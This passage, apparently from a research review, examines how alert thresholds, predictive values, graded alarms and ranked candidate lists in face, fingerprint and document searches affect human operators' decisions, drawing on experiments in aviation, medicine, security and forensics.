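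This rule of thumb works if the fault rate mainly determines the best threshold, but it fails if the penalties for errors matter more, because the best threshold may then have a PPV that looks poor. In the batch where students lost only 9 points for a false alarm and 50 for a miss, the best threshold had a PPV of about 69 percent, so nearly a third of the red cues would have been wrong. The students who could see the PPV chose, on average, a threshold with a PPV of 82 percent, which would lose them nearly 30 percent more points than the best one. The students who saw sensitivity and specificity instead of the PPV chose a lower threshold, which was closer to the best.

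Rare targets would make the problem much worse. Botzer and colleagues predict that, with fewer than one fault in 1,000 items, people who see PPV would set extremely high thresholds and detect very few faults. In the example of 10,000 cases and 100 targets, the best threshold has a PPV of 7.7 percent. An operator who insisted on 80 percent would receive about six flags and catch about five targets. The students never worked with a fault rate below 15 percent, so this remains a prediction. They had also all taken statistics courses, where 95 percent is the customary standard of confidence, and people without that training may aim for a different figure.

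A display could avoid the problem by showing the expected total cost of each setting. But a computer that can calculate this can also find the setting with the lowest cost, which leaves the operator little to do. Botzer and colleagues therefore recommend that software set the threshold wherever it can, and that people adjust it only where it can't.

### Why experience is a poor guide

People did slightly better in an earlier experiment. Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), as Botzer and colleagues describe it, compared people who set their own warning threshold with people whose system adjusted it to the best value automatically. The two groups performed almost equally well, even though about 30 percent of the manual adjustments went in the wrong direction. This could happen if most of the wrong adjustments were small, or were made near the best setting, where the exact position makes little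 difference. A wrong adjustment is more harmful when the threshold is already far from the best setting.

*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) analyses when users can adjust a threshold adequately and concludes that they often can't. One reason is that their strong reactions to false alarms make it hard for them to determine the right setting. The other is that they have trouble collecting the information they would need.

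Even at the best threshold in the example of 10,000 cases, operators handle about 36 false alarms for every miss. They don't see the misses, so almost everything they experience gives them a reason to raise the threshold.

A similar imbalance appears in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a tool at Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya. The tool checks clinicians' notes and responds with green, yellow or red. Penda's teams adjusted it over many rounds, partly in response to user feedback. They found that when the threshold for reporting a problem is too low, the excess alerts are obvious at once and clinicians may begin to ignore them. Users get no such signal when the threshold is too high. The tool also had no simple setting for the threshold, which depended mainly on the wording of the instructions to the language model. A clinician who wanted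 fewer alerts therefore had to ask the team that wrote those instructions.

Collecting better information takes a long time when targets are rare. If a system's true sensitivity is 75 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 72 real targets. With one target in every 100 cases, an operator would have to follow up some 7,200 cases, including the unflagged ones, which few workplaces check. Finding out whether a slightly different threshold would do better takes many more. Even the students on the production line, who learned the truth about every item within seconds, adjusted too little to the costs.

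### A threshold that suits one person may not suit another

So far the problem has been to find one best threshold, but operators differ in skill, and Gadala and colleagues show that it is hard to guess which setting suits whom. In their example of a car's collision warning, novice drivers might need the more sensitive setting because they often overlook hazards. But novices may also brake dangerously at false alarms that an expert would ignore, so the less sensitive setting might be safer for them. Researchers have observed both effects, and the designer would need a trial with real drivers to find out which is larger.

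In their own experiment, 47 participants, most of them students, used a simulated spell-checker to correct four passages of about 650 words against the clock. Each participant corrected one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive setting, and one of each with a more specific setting. On an easy passage, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13 misspelled words but also 9 correct ones. The specific setting highlighted only 3 correct words but missed 6 misspellings. Both settings therefore made nine errors on that passage, with different mixes of misses and false alarms.

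On the easy passages, stronger editors left 30 percent fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while weaker editors did better with the specific one. On the difficult passages, weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the threshold made almost no difference to stronger editors. An employer would therefore have had to consider both the editor's ability and the difficulty of the text to choose the best setting.

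Gadala and colleagues measured editing ability by counting the errors that participants left in the same four passages, so the measure of skill is not independent of the result. When they instead used scores from a separate spelling dictation, the link between ability and the better threshold on easy passages was no longer statistically significant. The combined effect of ability, difficulty and threshold was significant on three of the four measures they tried and narrowly missed significance on the fourth. There is reasonable evidence that the best setting varies with the person and the task, but the 30 percent figure comes from one group on one kind of passage.

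At the end, the participants said which of the two settings they would rather work with. Thirty-five had a preference, and they were not significantly more likely to choose the setting with which they had made fewer errors. Better spellers did not choose more wisely, and neither did people for whom the settings made a large difference. With only 35 people, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to choose well. The participants also never set a threshold themselves, and nobody told them how they had scored. Still, an employee deciding which setting to keep often has no such feedback either, only an impression of how the tool behaves and no record of the errors that got through.

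### What eight sleep specialists wanted

Professionals might be better than students at judging thresholds in their own field. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) worked with eight professional scorers of sleep recordings in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. These scorers look for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the brain's electrical activity and help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. They marked arousals both by hand and with an AI detector.

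The researchers had set the detector's threshold low, at 0.11, because they considered a missed arousal worse than a false one. They expected the human scorers to remove the false alarms. A threshold of 0.29 would have given the highest F1, which weighs PPV and sensitivity equally. To judge the results, they combined the marks of nine human scorers (the eight participants and the clinic's original scorer) into a consensus on about six hours of recordings. The detector alone found 73 of the 76 arousals in that consensus but produced 137 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of its marks were wrong.

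Four of the eight participants wanted a higher threshold, three thought the current one was appropriate and one wanted it lower. Those who wanted it higher mostly complained about lost time. One would rather have added a few missed arousals than deleted many false ones.

That preference makes sense only if the scorer would notice the forgotten ones. Working alone, the nine scorers found an average of only 53 of the 76 arousals. But the participants were right that the false alarms were a problem. When they reviewed their own work with the detector's help, their sensitivity rose from about two thirds to 84 percent, while their PPV fell from about half to 44 percent. The detector's low threshold relied on people to weed out the false alarms, but they added many of its suggestions, including false ones, and rarely deleted anything, so their average F1 stayed at 0.57.

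The results cannot show whether 0.11 or a higher threshold is right, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss an arousal than to count one too many. Even the consensus is uncertain, since the scorers often disagreed and the people being assessed had helped to create it.

Kraft and colleagues also asked whether users should have a slider to adjust the threshold, and six of the eight said no. So although half the group wanted the default moved in one direction, most did not want to tune it themselves. The researchers suggest offering two or three tested presets instead of a slider.

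A sample of eight is too small to show much about what sleep specialists in general would want. With six of the eight opposed, the share opposed among all specialists could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. If specialists were evenly divided, a sample of eight would still produce a split at least as lopsided as six to two about 29 percent of the time. The participants also answered the questionnaire after working at one fixed threshold, so their answers don't show whether they would have used a slider well. The study is useful mainly as a reminder that some professionals may not want a control that designers believe would benefit them.

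### The case for giving people control

The best evidence in favour of user control comes from a simulated computer security task. *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) compared a warning system whose threshold users could choose with one whose threshold was fixed low. A low threshold is the conventional choice where misses are dangerous. People who could choose the threshold trusted and accepted the system more, reported a lower workload, complied with its alarms more often and performed better.

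The comparison does not separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of a higher threshold, because users who could choose preferred higher thresholds and so tended to work with fewer false alarms. A fixed system with a higher threshold might have produced much of the same improvement. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need a third group who worked with thresholds that other people had chosen. The choices also partly reflected temperament, because people who were more willing to take financial risks set higher thresholds. In a real security team, two analysts protecting the same network could miss different numbers of attacks because one is more willing to take risks.

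Control may also make people more willing to use a system. In forecasting experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This willingness matters because a well-set alarm is no use if everybody ignores it. But their participants changed individual forecasts, whereas changing a threshold affects every later case, so a nurse who wrongly raises an alert threshold may harm many patients without noticing.

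In a study by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), as summarised by Botzer and colleagues, users of a forecasting system were more satisfied when they could alter the display and choose the forecasting model. Their forecasts were no more accurate overall, because some of them chose inferior models. Those who chose accurate models did significantly better than people who were given the same models without a choice. Control over a system may therefore help people use it well, provided they choose an accurate model.

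This is an argument for presets. A hospital or a bank could test a few thresholds and let operators choose among them, which would give operators some control and rule out the worst settings. In the production-line experiment, students could set the threshold at any of 800 positions on a bar. That was far more precision than anyone could use, because harm changes little near the best setting, and it also allowed extreme choices. Botzer and colleagues excluded six participants from their two analyses for such choices, typically because they had left the line at one end of the bar for a whole batch. With presets, operators might still always pick the one with the fewest alerts, so somebody would have to check that even the highest threshold was safe. None of these experiments compared presets with a slider.

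Operators' local knowledge is a better reason to involve them than their skill at setting thresholds. In the experiments, people were worst at converting costs into a threshold, but the people who do the work may be the only ones who can state those costs. It would make sense to ask them for the costs and the available time, then let an analyst or the software calculate the threshold. They should also see how many flags and misses to expect before the threshold is put into use.

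*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for automated systems that coordinate patient care, divides the work in a similar way. The system first runs at a cautious threshold and only records what it would have done. Clinicians who did not design the care pathway then judge a sample of cases, with extra cases from near the threshold. The person responsible for the pathway uses their judgments to weigh the burden of alerts against missed cases, then chooses a threshold and records the reasons. If signs of alert fatigue later pass a set limit, the system goes back to recording without acting until clinicians have reviewed new cases. The process also starts again if the pathway, the policies or the underlying model changes.

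The framework sets a working minimum of a few hundred cases from each pathway and unit, which it describes as unvalidated. If one case in 100 is a real target, 300 cases will contain about three targets. That many cases may be enough to reveal an intolerable number of false alarms, but three targets provide very little information about how many the system will miss.

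## How does the threshold change the way people respond to alerts?

People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond to the next one more slowly, or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Ruskin, Rice and Corvin (2020) describe an extreme case in *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, someone had inhibited the combustible-gas alarm for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not disturb the crew at night.

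### How a lower threshold can reach fewer targets

When a designer lowers a threshold to miss fewer targets, the system flags more targets but far more non-targets, so PPV falls. Operators find that most flags are wrong and want more evidence before acting on one. With this stricter response criterion, they can miss more targets than they did before the threshold was lowered.

The table uses the example of 10,000 cases and 100 targets to show how large this effect could be. It gives the number of targets operators finally act on if they respond in different ways. Operators who "match" respond to a randomly chosen share of flags equal to the PPV. The others examine every flag using independent evidence, and can tell targets from non-targets as well as the system can. They set their response criterion using the formula for the best likelihood ratio, with PPV in place of the base rate.

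| Threshold | PPV | Targets flagged | Reached if operators match | Reached if they act only when a target is more likely than not | Reached if they treat a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.90 | 50% | 18 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 1.34 | 7.7% | 75 | 6 | 30 | 71 |
| 0.59 | 3.2% | 92 | 3 | 22 | 82 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.34 to 0.59 raises the system's sensitivity from 75 to 92 percent. Operators who weigh the errors as the designer does then reach 82 targets instead of 71, but operators who act only when a target is probable reach 22 instead of 30. So a low threshold can cause even careful, skilled operators to miss more targets if they mind false alarms more than the designer did.

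### How closely do responses follow PPV?

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the proportion of warnings that were correct (PPV) and timed how quickly volunteers responded. The volunteers also did a background tracking task, and bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings. They responded quickly when PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low values, their response times split into a fast cluster and a slow one. These strategies, including responding slowly, were close to the best possible for the payoffs. Getty and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary.

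Other volunteers have responded less sensibly. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995) with alarms of varying reliability. Just under 10 percent of the participants ignored every alarm when 25 percent were true, or answered all of them when 75 percent were true. Most of the others answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching.

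Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't check them. If 75 percent are true and both errors are equally bad, answering every alarm gives the right decision 75 percent of the time, while answering a random 75 percent of them does so only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). In Meyer's 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants also adapted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to invalid ones until the end.

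People respond differently to alarms when they can check them. In four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The researchers varied how often faults occurred, which moved the share of alarms that were correct (PPV) between 10 and 90 percent while the alarm's ability to detect faults stayed the same. When participants had no way to check, most either followed at least 90 percent of alarms or ignored at least 90 percent. They ignored that many only when PPV was 50 percent or less.

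Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could look up whether an alarm was true. This held even when checking took more effort, but they ignored alarms again when a second task became more demanding. A low threshold is therefore safer where staff can check alarms quickly and have time to do so, which is often not the case on a hospital ward with many alarms.

Schuler also pooled results from many experiments in which people worked with an imperfect aid while doing another task. People were more likely to comply with an alert without checking it when PPV was higher (a regression slope of 0.74), and more likely to rely on the absence of an alert without checking when NPV was higher (0.89). They checked more often when the system was less accurate. In Schuler's own experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to pay more attention to a tracking task, which might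 have looked like carelessness to someone who saw only the detection results.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less. If each type of error affected only one of these behaviours, a designer could choose between the errors by deciding which behaviour matters more. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found roughly this pattern in a simulated flight task. Participants also watched gauges for system failures, with an aid that added either five false alarms or five misses to ten failures. Monitoring of the gauges was worse with the false alarms, and performance on the other tasks was worse with the misses.

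A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found a more complicated pattern when they compared no aid, a perfect aid, one that made only false alarms and one that made only misses. Both imperfect aids were right 60 percent of the time. Misses reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Participants whose aid made false alarms did worse at tracking than those with no aid. One possible reason is that false alarms are easy to notice and damage trust in the whole system, whereas people may never notice a miss.

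Alternatively, reliance may be fragile whatever the errors are, because people hate missing something dangerous. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested these ideas with 72 students who looked for a digit 3 in a blurry picture. A cue indicated whether the digit was there, and students could give up 2 points to see the picture again. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost 10 for a wrong one, so a second look raised their expected score if it cut their chance of error by more than 10 percentage points.

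Half the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue. When the cue was prone to false alarms (PPV 60 percent, NPV 80 percent), the cancer group often paid for a second look whether or not the cue raised an alarm, while the tissue group rarely did. The framing made little difference with the other cues. This suggests that false alarms reduce trust in an all-clear mainly when a miss seems dangerous.

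The evidence for that reading is thin, since the interaction between framing and type of system only just reached statistical significance. The students also double-checked "no target" cues more than "target" cues when both were right 80 percent of the time. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that people are especially reluctant to rely on the absence of an alert. An earlier experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) is consistent with this, because small differences in NPV changed participants' behaviour a great deal.

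*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports the strongest result in favour of false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were on a conflicting course. For 12 pilots, the alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms. For another 12, it had a lower threshold and made four false alarms for every miss.

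| | Equal errors | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms per 80 aircraft | 10 and 10 | 4 and 16 |
| Alerts that were right | 78% | about 70% |
| Silences that were right | 71% | over 80% |
| Pilots' ability to tell conflicts from non-conflicts (*d′*) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 274 | 245 |

The pilots who got more false alarms were much better at finding conflicts and also tracked better. They responded about a second slower in some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect. But a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft approach, so Wickens and Colcombe think the delay may have helped accuracy. They could not fully explain the improvement, which was much larger than the slight difference in sensitivity between the two alerts would suggest.

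Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. Dixon and colleagues compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses. Wickens and Colcombe called their first alert "miss-prone", but it made as many false alarms as misses, so the pilots had reason to doubt both its alarms and its silence. PPV alone can't explain the conflicting results, because it was similar for the 2006 false-alarm-prone aid (about 67 percent) and the pilots' low-threshold alert (about 70 percent).

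The frequency of conflicts matters more when applying the pilots' result elsewhere. When the first alert stayed silent, there was a conflict nearly three times in ten, so pilots had to keep watching the traffic. A lower threshold made silence more reliable, which let them give more attention to tracking. When only 1 percent of cases are targets, 99.7 percent of unflagged cases are already non-targets at a threshold of 1.34, and lowering the threshold to 0.59 raises that only to 99.9 percent. Operators can rely on silence barely more than before, but they have to deal with nearly three times as many flags. Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending their result to systems in which well under half of the alerts are correct.

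### What air traffic controllers did

Laboratory volunteers know that nobody will die if they ignore an alarm. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect instead among working controllers, whose system alerts them when two aircraft may come too close. They used radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft then changed course, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation.

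Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared. Ruskin and colleagues attribute the result to the controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task. The radar screen was also their main source of information, so the alert mostly backed up what they could already see.

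This is good evidence that frequent false alarms don't always cause people to stop responding. It is weaker evidence about very low thresholds, because about 53 percent of the alerts were true, a higher share than the level at which Manzey and colleagues' volunteers began to ignore nearly all alerts. A comparison among five facilities could also miss an effect that was equally strong at all of them.

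Some aviation alerts are wrong much more often. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. At one West African centre, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). The absence of a cry-wolf effect at a false-alert rate of 47 percent is weak evidence of how controllers respond at these higher rates.

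### Why better operators may see worse alarms

Controllers who act early also make the alarm look less accurate. Ruskin and colleagues note that if a controller has already dealt with a conflict when the alert goes off, the alert counts as false. Meyer and Bitan (2002) make the general point in the title of their paper, *Why better operators receive worse warnings*.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 cases would become dangerous if nobody intervened, and that a skilled operator fixes 80 of them before the system reacts, leaving 20 targets. At the same threshold of 1.34, PPV falls from 7.7 to 1.6 percent, although the system hasn't changed. An organisation that compares PPV between teams could therefore wrongly conclude that its best team has a faulty alarm.

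The skilled operator has more reason than a novice to ask for a higher threshold. But the system still flags 15 of the 20 targets that the operator failed to notice, among about 900 false alarms.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an alarm. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did.

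This is partly because searchers want more evidence before reporting something they rarely find. If the two curves are two standard deviations apart, someone who tried only to be right as often as possible would catch 84 percent of targets when half the cases are targets, but only about 10 percent when one case in 100 is, as in the earlier example. People also give up a search sooner when they rarely find anything. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, notes that luggage screeners may be punished for missing a weapon, but that the rarity of weapons encourages a stricter criterion.

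The same problem affects operators who examine flagged cases, because the prevalence of targets among the cases they see is the PPV. Flagging should help, since targets are more common among flagged cases than among all cases, but lowering the threshold until the PPV is 3.2 percent removes much of that benefit.

### Alarms with more than one level

A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, shows both that a case was flagged and how likely the flag is to be correct. In the example of 10,000 cases, the 964 flags could be split into 37 red alerts with scores above 2.90 and about 927 amber ones with scores between 1.34 and 2.90. Half the red alerts would be correct, compared with 6 percent of the amber ones. Operators could respond to red alerts immediately and check amber ones when they had time.

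But about 56 of the 75 flagged targets would be amber. If operators learned to ignore amber, the effective threshold would rise to 2.90 and total harm would nearly double. A graded alert therefore helps only if somebody still responds to the lower level.

Experiments comparing graded (or "likelihood") alarms with binary ones have given mixed results. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people doing two tasks trusted a likelihood alarm more than a binary one, complied with it more and did better at both tasks. In an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues (1988), with six students and about 8,000 trials, the graded alarm helped only when the students' tracking task was difficult. Bustamante (2008), whom Swanson cites, also found that people made more accurate decisions with graded alerts, especially under a high workload.

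The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments did not benefit from a three-level alert. It slightly worsened their tracking in the first experiment, and in both it hurt performance when tracking was difficult. The counts in the paper suggest this was partly because the pilots had another signal to interpret, but the highest-level alerts were no more reliable than the ordinary two-level alert. With the lower threshold, about 71 percent of the highest-level alerts were right, almost the same as for the two-level alert. The amber level was right half the time.

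Swanson tested whether the spacing between levels matters. In her experiment, 115 students searched images of simulated cells for an abnormal one, which was present half the time. They worked without an aid, with a binary aid or with one of three graded aids. All the aids were equally sensitive, but the graded ones gave no verdict on cases near the middle. The last column gives the accuracy students would need on those cases to equal the binary aid if they followed the graded aid's verdict on all the others.

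| Aid | Cases with a verdict | Verdicts that were right | Accuracy needed on the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100% | 84% | – |
| Graded, narrow gap | 82% | 90% | 57% |
| Graded, medium gap | 64% | 94% | 66% |
| Graded, wide gap | 47% | 96% | 73% |

Students with any aid did better than those without one. The graded aids did slightly better on average than the binary aid, but neither that difference nor the differences among the graded aids were statistically significant. With 23 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. As the last column shows, a wider gap makes each verdict more reliable but leaves more cases to the operator, so it suits people who have the skill and time to judge those cases well.

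### Showing analysts a probability

Some security tools show analysts a confidence score for every alert. The score could help an analyst who knows what probability justifies an investigation, but one who reads 30 percent as "probably nothing" may close an alert that the organisation would want to pursue.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display for analysts in security operations centres, who decide whether to escalate or close each alert. It would show a calibrated probability of an attack, a label for uncertainty and a recommendation based on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. They assumed that a missed attack is 10 times as bad, so the system should recommend escalation when the probability is above 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

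Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts as fixed rules applied to a public set of network records, so no real analysts took part. For the basic display, the rule was to escalate above 50 percent. For the display of raw confidence scores, it was to escalate above 70 percent, because they assumed this display would make analysts demand more certainty. For the proposed display, it was to escalate whenever the calibrated probability was above 9.1 percent. The table shows the results for one of their two detection models, a logistic regression.

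| Simulated display | Rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Above 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Raw confidence | Above 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Proposed | Above 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

The large fall in cost comes from calibrating the scores and lowering the cut-off, in a simulation where analysts always follow the recommendation. With the other model, a random forest, the raw-confidence rule cost slightly less than the basic one, so the harm attributed to displaying raw confidence was not consistent across the models. The uncertainty label did not change the decisions because it triggered escalation for probabilities between 45 and 55 percent, which were already far above the cut-off.

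Real analysts might not escalate an alert that shows a probability of 10 percent. In the production-line experiment by Botzer and colleagues, students who could see predictive values aimed for values of about 95 percent, whatever the errors cost. Analysts with a similar standard would overrule most low-probability recommendations, which would reduce the savings in the simulation.

Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned an experiment in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would each judge the same alerts with all three displays. It could show whether people follow the recommendation at first, but not whether they would stop responding after weeks of false alarms. Participants would not find out whether their decisions were right, so they could not learn how many of the alerts were false.

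## What changes when the machine gives a ranked list instead of an alarm?

Operators tired of an alarm may prefer a ranked list of candidates, such as the faces police receive when they search a database with a photograph of an unknown robber.

What appears on a ranked list depends on its length, which is the number of candidates the system returns, and on the minimum score a candidate needs to appear. Italy's police face-search system, SARI, uses a fixed length. It searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026).

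### A list always has a first entry

Without a minimum score, somebody comes first on the list even if the right person isn't in the database. A minimum score lets the system return an empty list, but it works well only if a score means the same thing in every search. The table shows invented scores for four searches.

| Search | Is the person in the database? | First candidate | Second | Third |
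|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear photo | Yes | 91 (correct) | 78 | 75 |
| B, blurred photo | Yes | 62 (correct) | 51 | 49 |
| C, clear photo | No | 79 | 68 | 66 |
| D, blurred photo | No | 53 | 52 | 50 |

The right person ranks first whenever he is in the database, but the scores don't show whether a list includes him. A minimum score of 80 removes every stranger but also the correct candidate in search B. A minimum of 60 keeps him but returns three strangers in search C. The gap between first and second place is 11 points in both searches, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

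A larger database makes this harder. If a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the minimum score, a search of 10 million images will return about ten strangers.

Accuracy tests often leave out searches that have no correct match. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites a test in which one commercial program put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90 percent of the time. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the database, and it doesn't include the errors people make when they choose from the list.

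A longer list of faces is more likely to include the right person, but people may search it less accurately. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms, fewer correct identifications and slower, less confident decisions than shorter lists, for experienced reviewers as well as novices. People who found the right face usually did so quickly, and those who didn't tended to end up guessing.

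### How well do people read the list?

White and colleagues tested people on the software that Australian passport staff use to look for fraud. The software compares each applicant's photo with existing passport photos, and a match under another name suggests a false identity. In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists of eight faces. Half the lists included an earlier photo of the applicant. The other faces were the closest matches from a database of more than a million images.

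The students judged 45 percent of the lists for adults correctly, 41 percent for adolescents and 39 percent for children. In a second experiment, passport staff and a comparison group had 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

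Staff who used the software every day, checking about 60 lists on average, did no better than untrained people. Years of employment made no difference. Specialist examiners chose the wrong person less often, but they were just as likely as the others to say nobody matched when the right person was on the list.

The researchers had put the faces in random positions, so these errors don't come from the order of the list. White and colleagues attribute them partly to the long gap between photos and partly to the fact that software searching millions of faces finds strangers who look very much like the person being searched for.

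Fraud is also much rarer in practice than in the experiment. The paper cites one estimate of 1 in 400 passport applications, so someone who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. If they still chose somebody on half the lists without a match, they would make about 200 false accusations for every fraudulent application. Reviewers would probably become more reluctant to choose anyone instead, and so miss more fraud, as the volunteers who searched for rare tools did.

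### Does position on the list sway judgment?

The best-known study of this question concerns fingerprints. Software compares a crime-scene mark with a database of stored prints, and an examiner decides whether any of the closest candidates match. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) gives the full account of the experiment, which Dror and colleagues published in a journal in 2012.

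Researchers sent each of 23 qualified examiners candidate lists for 160 fingerprint marks as part of their normal casework, without telling them about the study. Half the marks came with 10 candidates and half with 20. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The examiners had to compare each mark with every candidate on its list, for a total of 55,200 comparisons, including 1,832 with the true match.

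| Position of the true match | Share that examiners failed to identify |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Examiners missed 27.4 percent of the true matches, either by ruling them out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. The differences between positions were not statistically significant. Examiners did spend more time on a true match when it came first. In quick comparisons, they were also more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers looked for that pattern after the overall comparison had found no effect of position.

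Examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of candidates at or near the top of the list. In 37 of these cases the examiner had identified more than one person from the same list, probably by clicking the wrong button, which leaves 12 that need another explanation. Some of the errors occurred when the true match was further down the list, which Dror and Wertheim take as proof that position biased the examiners. This is not conclusive, because the wrong prints near the top were probably also the most similar to the mark, so an examiner who overlooked the true match could have chosen a look-alike wherever it appeared.

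In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that position no longer reflected similarity. Examiners made 31 false identifications across the shuffled and unshuffled lists, again concentrated at the top. They missed more true matches on the shuffled lists. In a third experiment, neither shuffling nor the position of the match had an overall effect on misses.

Two recent experiments tested similar effects in face searches, though neither used working examiners. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 online volunteers a suspect's photo and three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. The first candidate always had a confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, but the order of the faces was random. Volunteers rated the first candidate most similar to the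 suspect (4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 and 3.2). Yet they were about equally likely to identify each of the three as the criminal. Score and position always went together, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the ratings.

More worryingly, 74 percent of the volunteers identified somebody even though the right person was not on the list. Stewart and Kukucka suggest reminding users that the right person may be absent. Their most cautious proposal is to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates, but people missed more matches on shuffled fingerprint lists, which is a reason to test the proposal before adopting it.

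Naser and colleagues asked 180 untrained volunteers to study a face for five seconds and then look for it among 50 candidates. When the face was absent, volunteers still chose somebody on 28 percent of lists if they saw the candidates in a grid, 41 percent if they saw four at a time, and 40 percent if they saw one at a time. Similarity percentages had no significant overall effect.

Percentages may have mattered when people saw one face at a time. On lists without the right face, those volunteers chose somebody 24 percent of the time when there were no percentages, 44 percent when there were, and 52 percent when the researchers told them to ignore the percentages. With only 20 people in each group, this pattern was not statistically significant. Still, the grid's advantage may depend on whether the screen also shows percentages.

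A candidate's position and score influence where people look and how similar the candidate seems, but the evidence that they change final decisions is mixed. There is much stronger evidence that people are willing to choose someone even when the correct person isn't on the list, and they still do so when the list is shuffled.

### When can a reader stop?

Face-search lists are short enough to read to the end, but many rankings are not. Lawyers may have to find every relevant document among a million files. Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, may have thousands of abstracts to screen. In technology-assisted review, software learns from the documents people have already judged and puts the unread ones most likely to be relevant first, but someone has to decide when to stop reading.

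People in these fields use "recall" to mean sensitivity, the share of relevant documents found. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a 2025 survey of published reviews, gives the usual benchmark for recall as at least 95 percent. Researchers have considered targets as low as 55 percent, according to *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*.

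Finding nearly all the targets can require a great deal of reading. In the example of 10,000 cases and 100 targets, reading the top 964 cases finds 75 targets, but finding 95 means reading about 3,670. Each of the 20 extra targets takes, on average, more than 130 extra cases to find. After those 3,670 cases, about one in 360 of the next cases is a target.

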